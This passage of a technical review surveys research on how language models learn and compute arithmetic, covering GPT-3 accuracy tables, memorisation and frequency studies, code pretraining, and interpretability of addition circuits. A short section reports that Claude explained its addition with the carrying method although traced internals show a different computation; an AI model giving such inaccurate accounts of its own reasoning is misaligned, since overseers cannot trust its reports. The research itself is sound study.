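Only the claim about the objective is plainly true of general language models, and only during pretraining, because many developers later reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Next-token prediction treats the "124" in "48 plus 76 is 124" like any other token. But a model that can add will predict that token better, so every sum in the corpus gives the model some practice at addition. The claim that the text contained no arithmetic is almost certainly false for a model trained on ordinary web pages. Whether the model saw a particular sum depends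 partly on how many sums the corpus contains.

### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, on ten arithmetic tasks. Each task had 2,000 random questions, and only exactly correct answers counted. The "three-digit" tasks used whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the other tasks followed the same pattern. The table gives percentage accuracy for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters. The scores without solved examples in the prompt come from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

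| Task | No examples | Several examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |
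| Two operations on single digits | 9.8 | 21.3 |

A few solved examples more than doubled the model's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers. So few examples can hardly have taught it to add, but they probably helped it recognise the task and the expected form of the answer. The scores without examples therefore understate what the model had learned in pretraining.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. They searched the training data for each three-digit test question in two forms, such as "345 + 678 =" and "345 plus 678". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions.

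The 900 three-digit numbers form 810,000 ordered pairs. If the corpus covered these pairs at the 0.85% rate found in the test, it would contain about 6,900 of them. Accuracy of 80.2% would mean correct answers for about 650,000 pairs, roughly 94 times as many. The coverage estimate is rough because it is based on only 17 matches, but the true figure is unlikely to be far above 11,000 pairs. It may well be lower than 6,900, because the test also included one- and two-digit numbers, which are more common in text.

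The search would have missed a sum written in a column, on a receipt or as "the sum of 345 and 678". It would also have missed the same two numbers in the opposite order, though that could at most double the coverage. For memorisation to explain the result, the missed forms would have to cover nearly a hundred times as many pairs as the two forms in the search. This seems unlikely, but a large corpus could hold that many sums. If sums appeared at random, about 1.3 million would cover 80% of the pairs, allowing for repeats. At ten tokens each, they would take up 13 million tokens. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) puts the size of the Pile, an open collection of English text, at about 207 billion tokens.

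The subtraction results are further evidence against memorisation. The search found far fewer of the subtraction questions than of the addition questions, but GPT-3 answered more of the subtraction questions correctly. Brown and colleagues noticed that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake more likely to come from calculating than from recalling a memorised table. They give no count of these mistakes, however, and a model that blended the answers to several similar sums could also be slightly wrong.

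### Common numbers and rare ones

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, so outside researchers turned to models whose training data was public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and compared those counts with the model's accuracy. The first number in each question was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50, which gave 5,000 questions for each operation.

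Their measure is the performance gap,

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

They calculated it for the frequency of the first number alone, and for how often that number appeared within a few words of the second number or the correct answer. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Operation and examples in the prompt | Average accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
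|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition, 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication, 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication, 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |

With two examples, multiplication accuracy was at most about 22% for the rarest first numbers and at least 78% for the most common. The gap was much smaller for addition. If accuracy on the most common numbers was at least average, accuracy on the rarest was still at least 71%. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model with proper arithmetic skills should do about equally well on common and rare numbers, and that the results raise doubts about how far the models generalise.

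The gaps are a fair reason for doubt, but they do not prove memorisation. Numbers that are common in text tend to be small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply. The ten most common first numbers probably include many single digits, while the rarest are probably awkward numbers such as 83 and 97. A model with a general but error-prone method would then also show a large gap. Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may be involved and make no causal claim. However, size is harder to use as an explanation for one of their examples, in which accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23.

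A general method could also depend on frequency through its inputs. The model has to learn a vector for each number, and it gets more practice with common numbers than with rare ones. The same procedure for adding would then work less well when it starts from a poorly learned vector. (The rare numbers in this test still occur millions of times, so this may matter more for longer numbers.)

The larger gaps for numbers that occur near the correct answer look more like memorisation, because they concern something closer to the sum itself. But they have the same weakness, since a small second number gives an answer close to the first, and nearby numbers often appear together in lists and dates.

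A gap of zero would not prove that the model has a general method either. With only 5,000 questions, a large model could have learned all the answers, and a model with perfect accuracy can't have a gap. GPT-J-6B reached 100% accuracy when converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, and its gap disappeared. A better test would compare numbers of equal difficulty, or change how often a number appears in the corpus and retrain the model.

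### Learning arithmetic from code and worked methods

Text can teach a model how to calculate without containing the answer to the sum it is later asked to solve. Program code might do this, since it is full of numbers and explicit procedures. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested this by training five models, each with 374 million parameters, on each of several mixtures of web text and code.

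In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added code until it made up half the data. They then gave the models multiple-choice arithmetic questions without examples and fitted straight lines relating code to accuracy. These are the percentages the lines predict.

| Digits | Fixed total, no code | Fixed total, 50% code | Fixed text, no code | Fixed text, 50% code |
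|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 41 | 37 | 46 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 17 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 27 | 17 | 34 |
| 4 | 22 | 29 | 17 | 35 |
| 5 | 25 | 31 | 19 | 39 |

The predictions are only approximate. With no code, the models in both series had the same training, yet the fitted lines start at different values. When the total was fixed, accuracy rose to a peak at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall, which a straight line can't show. Still, the experiment is better evidence than a comparison of finished models from different developers, because Petty and colleagues changed the mixture themselves. The fixed-total series is more convincing because in the other series, models with more code also trained for longer, which could account for part of their larger gains.

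It is less clear that the models learned to calculate. In one published question, the model must find 68,824 × 42,716 among seven options, two of which are "banana" and "house". A model that could only rule out those two words would score 20% by guessing among the other five, close to many of the scores without code. A model could do better by estimating the answer's length and checking its last digit. The true product has ten digits and ends in 4, which leaves two options, and a rough estimate of its size is enough to choose between them. The models may have learned to make such estimates from code, but this would not have raised their scores on GPT-3's exact-answer tests.

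The code may also have taught arithmetic directly. Petty and colleagues did no additional filtering, so any calculations in comments, test cases or examples remained. One would have to remove those calculations and repeat the experiment to show that the structure of code is what helps.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked backwards from a model's answers to the documents that made them more likely. Ideally, one would remove a document, train the model again and see what changed, but this is far too expensive for millions of documents. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training:

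influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of its answer, and L is the loss on document x. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A document has positive influence if training on it a little more would make the answer more probable.

They applied this to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked five million pretraining documents. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered linear equations, the slope of a line between two points, and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

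If the models were retrieving stored answers, we would expect documents containing those answers to rank highly. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only two of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they included it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that did not rank highly, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

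The influential documents more often explained a method or used it on other numbers. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same type, as they would if they contributed a reusable procedure. Some of this agreement seems to come from the layout of the worked answers, but it was mostly absent for superficially similar questions that required no reasoning.

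The five million documents contain only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, so the most important documents could be missing. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, and I agree for sums as simple as theirs, whose answers must be common. But a model could learn that 7 − 4 = 3 from so many documents that no single one has much influence. The answer's absence from the top documents is therefore stronger evidence for the slope questions than for basic arithmetic.

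### Taking arithmetic out of the corpus, or putting it in

Changing the training data is a more direct test than tracing influence. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether language models can work out how zero behaves, removed text containing numbers or arithmetic symbols from OpenWebText. The researchers trained one model on the remaining text and another on an unfiltered sample of the same size, then measured both models' perplexity on five sets of arithmetic problems. The model trained on the filtered text had much higher perplexity, as expected of a model unfamiliar with the symbols.

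This is evidence against the idea that language without numbers is enough to produce arithmetic. However, a model that has never seen "7" would do badly on "7 + 5" even if it had learned a suitable procedure, because it would have no useful vector for the symbol. A more revealing filter would keep dates, prices and page numbers but remove every calculation. If the model could still add after a few examples, it would have learned much of what it needed from ordinary uses of numbers.

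*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did the opposite and added synthetic mathematics problems, which replaced 0.09% of the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. The problems used arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 20 + 5 gives 2. The training problems contained none of the worked solutions to the test problems. The altered model solved more test problems than the ordinary one, including problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on.

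A model can therefore learn a method from less than a thousandth of its data and use it on new problems. But there are only 23 × 23 = 529 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 23, so it could easily have memorised the result of each operation. Only the way it chains the operations together has to generalise. Adding large numbers may work similarly, with memorised results for single digits and a general procedure for combining them.

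*Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Flan-T5 on generated sums before training them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the generated sums that also occurred in the GSM8K test, except those with single digits, the results were largely the same. The benefit of practising arithmetic evidently did not depend on having seen the tested sums. The models were still deliberately taught arithmetic, so the experiment tests the role of memorising particular sums, not whether arithmetic can arise without teaching.

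### Why the improvement looks sudden

GPT-3's largest version was far better at arithmetic than the next largest, which had 13 billion parameters. The smaller model solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, and every other task less than 10% of the time. Some researchers call a jump like this emergence, meaning that an ability appears suddenly once a model is large enough. Others attribute much of the jump to the scoring, because an exact-answer test gives no credit when even one digit is wrong.

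Suppose that a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and that the errors are independent. It then gets the whole answer right with probability

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵.

The model scores 8% if p is 60%, 33% if p is 80%, and 77% if p is 95%. A steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like almost no progress followed by rapid success. The larger model also has more than 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and models of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual rise.

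On three-digit addition, accuracy rose from under 10% to 80.2%. If we treat the answers as having three digits, accuracy on each digit would have gone from under 46% to about 93%, which is still a large improvement, though less dramatic than the rise in whole-answer accuracy.

Longer sums have more digits to get right, and the same arithmetic shows that GPT-3 also gets each digit right less often. If it had kept its 93% accuracy per digit, it would have solved about 69% of five-digit additions, not 9.3%. Assuming five-digit answers and independent errors, its accuracy per digit must have dropped to about 62%. Independence is doubtful, since one missed carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are completely right than independence predicts, so the real accuracy per digit may have been lower still. Reporting accuracy digit by digit for many model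 sizes would show how much of the jump comes from the scoring.

### Accuracy since GPT-3

Models with far fewer than 175 billion parameters now do simple addition and subtraction almost perfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models, which had no instruction tuning or fine-tuning for arithmetic. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 scored 100% on both tasks. OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 99% on addition and 99.5% on subtraction, and Gemma 2, with 9 billion, scored 98.5% and 99.5%.

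These results do not extend to long sums or to multiplication. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied how a smaller Gemma 2 model adds numbers of up to nine digits, and concluded that it had not learned general rules. The scores come from models released in 2024, so they do not show how well the leading models of 2026 do long sums and products without help. Those newer models can often write out intermediate steps or run a calculator program, and a correct product obtained with a calculator is little evidence of whether a model's own weights can multiply.

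## How language models add numbers

A model that answers "36 + 59 =" with a single token can't write out a carry or use a calculator, so it has to compute the whole sum in its layers. Researchers have traced this computation in several pretrained models. Many of their ideas come from studying a much smaller network that had learned only one kind of addition.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

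Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the method that the network had learned. It places the numbers at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds by turning. With modulus P, the numbers a and b correspond to the angles

α = 2πa/P and β = 2πb/P,

and their sum corresponds to α + β. A total of 113 or more simply passes the starting point again, so the remainder needs no separate step. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them as in the standard identities:

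cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Take 7 + 6 modulo 10, which gives the last digit of the ordinary sum. Each step around the circle is 36°, so 7 lies at 252° and 6 at 216°. Their cosines are −0.309 and −0.809, and their sines are −0.951 and −0.588. The identities give

cosine = (−0.309)(−0.809) − (−0.951)(−0.588) = −0.309

sine = (−0.951)(−0.809) + (−0.309)(−0.588) = 0.951,

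which is the point at 108°, or three steps from zero. The answer is 3.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by how close it lies to this point. On a single circle the scores are not very selective. The right answer, 3, gets a score of 1, but 2 and 4 get 0.81, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would get more than 0.99. The network therefore adds on five circles at once, each of which turns at a different rate k, and combines the results:

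score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), summed over the rates k.

In the example with ten numbers, using k = 1 and k = 3 together gives the right answer a score of 2 and every other candidate at most 0.5.

Nanda and colleagues also disabled either the circle mechanism or everything else at different points in training. They found that the mechanism formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

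Even networks this small don't always use the circle method. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some one-layer transformers add by a different method, which they named the "Pizza" algorithm. For ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, a language model must keep track of the sum's size as well as its remainder, because 7 plus 6 is 13 and not just 3 modulo 10.

### Size and remainder in GPT-2

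In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found signs of both in GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it solved 99.74% of the sums held back from training.

They then applied the model's unembedding layer to the vector after each of its 48 layers, to see what the model would have answered at that stage. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct one, so the model seemed to estimate the answer first and refine it later.

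They did the same with the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. This shows how much each layer raises or lowers the logit (the score before the model converts scores into probabilities) of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the logits of all the even numbers, while others mostly raised the logits of numbers near 108.

Any list of scores for the numbers from 0 to 519 can be written as a sum of waves with periods of 520/k, where k is a whole number. In GPT-2-XL, a few short waves stood out, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A short wave peaks at every number that has the right remainder when divided by the wave's period, while a long wave has a broad peak near the correct answer. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to single out 108.

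To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long ones or the short ones (periods of roughly 10 or less) from the layers' outputs. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent.

| Layers filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

They conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly determine its remainder. The model's mistakes fit this conclusion. Without long waves in the MLP layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

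However, attention and MLP layers don't divide the work as cleanly as this suggests. Removing the short waves lowered the score by 21 points when done only in the attention layers and by 2 points when done only in the MLP layers, but by 73 points when done in both. Each kind of layer must be able to make up for much of what the other has lost.

Zhou and colleagues found the same short periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, when they gave the models four solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. The answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's. This was true of all of GPT-4's errors, but that is weak evidence about its method. Its weights are not public, and someone who adds column by column and gets only the tens digit wrong will also be off by a multiple of 10.

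### The number helix

Fine-tuning on sums might create a mechanism that the original model lacks, so *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies three models without fine-tuning them. The paper tests each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They propose that the model's vector for a number a is approximately a fitted matrix C multiplied by the nine quantities

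a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100).

The first quantity forms a straight line, with larger numbers further along it. The others form circles, on which counting up returns to the same place every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. (The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so it adds nothing.) A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this version with four circles a generalised helix.

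Fu and colleagues found with their LSTM that a network can contain a periodic pattern without being able to use it, so a good fit does not show that a model uses the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the vector on that number's token with the fitted helix for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, averaged over 100 pairs of sums.

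| What they patched in | Rise in the logit | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The real vector for the right number | 8.34 | 100% |
| Generalised helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 | 73% |
| Powers of a, up to the ninth | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than a summary with the same number of dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's vectors hurt addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. However, the 86% is a share of the rise in a logit, not of the sums solved, and the test covers only sums the model already gets right.

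In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name first given to the modular network's method. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads provide 84% of the heads' combined effect. The model completes 80% of the prompts correctly when all but about 1% of its neurons are held at their average activity.

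Kantamneni and Tegmark show that a helix for the sum appears and which layers build it, but not how those layers combine the helices for the two numbers being added, which is the most important step. They suspect that MLP layers 14 to 18 use the identities for cosines and sines, but could not isolate that computation.

Without the circles, the line would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. But when they tried to add by combining positions on that line, they got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. Neighbouring numbers, which lie very close together on a long line, are far apart on a circle with only ten positions.

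### Neurons that vote

A rival account starts from individual neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer responds to the incoming vector with a certain strength, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that strength to the residual stream. If hₙ(a, b) is the activation of neuron n and vₙ(r) is how much its fixed vector favours the answer r, the neurons' direct contribution to the score of r is roughly

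Σ hₙ(a, b) × vₙ(r), summed over the neurons n.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined these neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, on all four basic operations. They focused on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and on problems in which every number, including the answer, was a single token.

Many neurons followed rules that a person can recognise. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to remainders, such as whether the first number is even, or to patterns in the digits. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. A result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178, and a second range rule that excludes 168 and 178 would leave only 158.

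About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to solve problems of one type. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also disabled the neurons whose rules applied to each individual problem, which lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

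"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. It also examined checkpoints from the training of Pythia-6.9B. The neurons took on their final heuristics gradually, and these already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint examined, about a sixth of the way through training. Unlike in the modular network, it found no sign of a new mechanism replacing an old one, though this could have happened before that checkpoint.

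There is good evidence that the rules matter, but the list of rules depends partly on the method used to find them. Nikankin and colleagues made the list by looking at patterns of activation, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the two overlapped by more than 60%. They acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model. A neuron with a smooth, wave-like response could pass this test for several rules without following any of them exactly.

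### Tracing 36 + 59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a third approach. Researchers replace a model's MLP layers with a substitute trained to imitate them. The substitute consists of features, units that each respond to something a person can often identify, such as a number ending in 6. Researchers can then follow which features activate which others on a particular prompt.

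According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary of the trace, Claude 3.5 used several paths in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at around 92, another computed the last digit as 5, and a third computed the last two digits as 95. Together they favoured 95.

The estimate can be rough. If the last digit is 5, the candidates are 75, 85, 95, 105 and so on, and any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95. In the school method, 6 + 9 makes 15, and the 1 moves to the tens column. The model can do without this explicit carry because its estimate already includes what the last digits add to the tens.

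The last digit of the answer seems to come from something like a memorised addition table. According to a review of the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one feature activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Covering every pair of digits would take only 55 such features if order doesn't matter, and they would work for numbers of any size. Memorising every sum of two numbers below 100 would take thousands of entries.

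This trace covers a single sum in a substitute for the real model. It shows how Claude can arrive at 95, but not how often Claude uses the same paths for other sums or how much of the original computation the substitute leaves out.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies appear to disagree partly because they describe different aspects of addition: the format of the numbers, the rules that individual neurons follow, or the algorithm as a whole.

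| Study | Model and numbers | What it describes best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer network, modulo 113 | The whole algorithm | Whether models trained on text use it |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, up to 260 | The format of the layers' outputs | How two remainders become the remainder of the sum |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Mainly GPT-J, 0 to 99 | The format of the numbers and the order of the steps | How the MLP layers combine two helices |
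| Nikankin and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3 8B, up to 1,000 | The rules of individual neurons | How a neuron can respond to a result the model has not yet given |
| *Circuit Tracing* | Claude, 36 + 59 | The paths for one sum | How closely the substitute matches the model |

The helix and the neuron rules are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to the wave cos(2π(a + b − 8)/10) is most active when the sum ends in 8. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a remainder rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads the ten-step circle of the helix. Similarly, a neuron that responds to a long wave, or to the line, would be most active over a range of answers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves and lines, the model kept about 75% of the performance that those neurons provide.

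The word "heuristic" can also mislead. A neuron that is active when the result lies between 150 and 180 depends on the result, so the model must already have combined the two numbers. This is easy for a range, because attention can copy both numbers' positions on the line to the last token, where a neuron can respond to the total. The remainder of a sum is harder to compute, because adding two points on a circle as vectors does not in general give the point for the sum. The trigonometric identities for that point require products of the two points' coordinates.

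The first of three more substantial disagreements is about how the model gets the last digit. Clock addition applies one rule to every pair of digits, while an addition table needs a separate entry for each pair. Both would produce the same answers and the same helix for the sum, but they would differ in the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The table might also be a product of Anthropic's method, because a substitute model designed to use only a few features at a time may divide one smooth computation into many separate entries.

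The two accounts also differ on whether the model first forms a common representation of the sum. In the Clock account, the later layers all read the helix for a + b, whereas in the heuristics account many neurons contribute independently to the answer's score. GPT-J fits the Clock account well, because patching in a helix for the sum at the last token restores much of the effect of the real vector. The evidence is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified methods as well. The main example for the heuristics account is a closely related Llama model, so the two groups may partly be describing different models.

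One could test this by changing the helix for the sum halfway through the model to represent 96 instead of 95. If the later neurons all depend on it, those for ranges and those for remainders should change together, and the model should answer 96. If they work independently, the change should affect only some of them.

The remaining disagreement is about attention. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention layers do most of the computing of the remainder, but in GPT-J the attention heads mostly move numbers around while the MLP layers add them. Some of GPT-J's later heads copy the helix for the sum from the MLP layers' output into the final scores. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, removing short waves from attention would disrupt a remainder that MLP layers had already computed. It could also keep the last digits from reaching the MLP layers. But that can't be the full explanation, because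 attention must also carry the size of each number, and removing the long waves there did almost no harm.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that we shouldn't expect a language model to have one mechanism per task. Nothing in training forces it to rely on a single method, so it can use several at once, even if some are much better than others. This fits the evidence on addition, but it makes any one account of how models add hard to refute, since a method that explains part of a model's behaviour can always be one of several. Estimating how much each method contributes would be more informative than showing again that it exists.

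### Where the method breaks

In GPT-J, 45.7% of wrong numerical answers were ten too low and another 27.9% were ten too high. A missed carry can make an answer ten too low, and Brown and colleagues attributed many of GPT-3's mistakes to missed carries. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference between GPT-J's ten-too-low answers and its other errors in how often the sum needed a carry. Missed carries could still cause some of the ten-too-low answers, but they can't explain the ones that are ten too high.

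A poor estimate of size explains both kinds of error. If the last digit is right but the estimate is off by more than 5, the nearest number with that last digit is ten too low or ten too high. GPT-J's final scores fit this explanation. They rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer have the scores closest to its own. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common and why GPT-J does worse with large numbers.

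Nikankin and colleagues tested another possible cause of Llama 3 8B's errors, a shortage of relevant rules. On average, the problems the model got wrong had more neurons with relevant rules than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This result is tentative because they compared only 50 problems of each kind.

None of these studies of pretrained models explains how the models add long numbers. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers only up to about 360, and Llama 3 up to 999. Even within that range, GPT-J's vectors shift abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept both numbers in each sum below 100 partly for this reason. When numbers take several tokens, a model also has to line up the matching parts of the two numbers and pass carries between parts. Because it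 writes the answer from left to right, it must work out any carry from the last digits before it writes the first, as in 995,999 + 4,001 = 1,000,000.

Models that treat each digit as a separate token have to solve this problem even for small sums. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer only on adding numbers with a fixed count of digits. The model split the task into parallel streams, one per digit, and used different algorithms for different positions. Its loss was high on one rare kind of sum. Its method looks more like column addition than like a helix, but because it learned only from sums, it does not show how a model trained on text would add. Nikankin and colleagues say their conclusions might not hold for models with single-digit tokens.

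Multiplication fits the helix less well. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, patching in the helix produced 66% of the real vector's effect, compared with 95% when it subtracted 23. Patching in the nine directions of greatest variation produced 85% for the multiplication, so multiplication must use something the helix leaves out, although this test covered only multiplication by a fixed number.

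The method for 36 + 59 also does not extend to large products for a more basic reason. It gives only a rough size and a last digit, which are enough for a two-digit answer but not for a ten-digit product, whose middle digits each depend on several digits of both factors.

### What the model says about its method

When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method is correct, but Anthropic points out that it does not match the paths traced inside the model.

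A model may describe carrying even when it computed the sum another way, because its training text contains many explanations of addition by people who carry. It learned to produce the sum in one step by having its weights adjusted to predict numbers, which didn't require it to be able to describe the method it learned. If the model writes out the columns before it answers, it may use them, because each written digit becomes part of the input for the next. An explanation given after a one-token answer can't have helped to produce that answer.

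### Addition in text without a written sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports that the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in some passages that contain no plus sign or request to add. One example is a journal citation in which the model must predict the year after reading the volume number. For a journal that published its first volume in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The 6 comes from the volume number, but the 9 is not in the text and has to come from what the model has learned about the journal. Other examples include tables of measurements in which the next entry follows from adding earlier ones.

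These cases suggest how a model could get practice at adding even if its training text contained few written sums, because years, ages, prices, times and page numbers often depend on one another. They also show a component working across tasks, since the feature handles the same pair of last digits in both a school exercise and a bibliography.

A feature that is active in both places may not do the same job in both. For instance, it might respond to numbers ending in 6 near anything related to the late 1950s without affecting the year the model predicts. If it does add in both places, replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 should change the predicted year from 1995 to 1998 and the answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

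## Where number representations come from and which models share them

The addition circuits in GPT-J and Llama 3 work on number vectors that contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Both models were trained on billions of words, so the waves could come from training on text in general or from training on addition. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a network on sums alone or by changing its training text.

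### Pretrained number vectors in an untrained network

Zhou and colleagues compared their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL with a second network of the same design that started from random weights. Both trained on the same 27,400 sums of numbers up to 260, but the second network went through them 500 times instead of 50. GPT-2-XL solved 99.74% of held-out sums, and the second network solved 94.44%. Neither the second network's number vectors nor the outputs of its layers contained the short waves. It had learned to estimate every answer to within 2, but it had no separate check on the last digit, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

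Zhou and colleagues then tried GPT-2 small. Trained from random weights, it solved only 53.95% of the test sums. They also trained it on the same sums with frozen token embeddings from the pretrained GPT-2 and random weights in all the other layers. This version reached 100% in all five runs, and much sooner.

The pretrained network's whole advantage on this task can therefore come from its embeddings. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with abstract data, the gain came from the inner layers instead.

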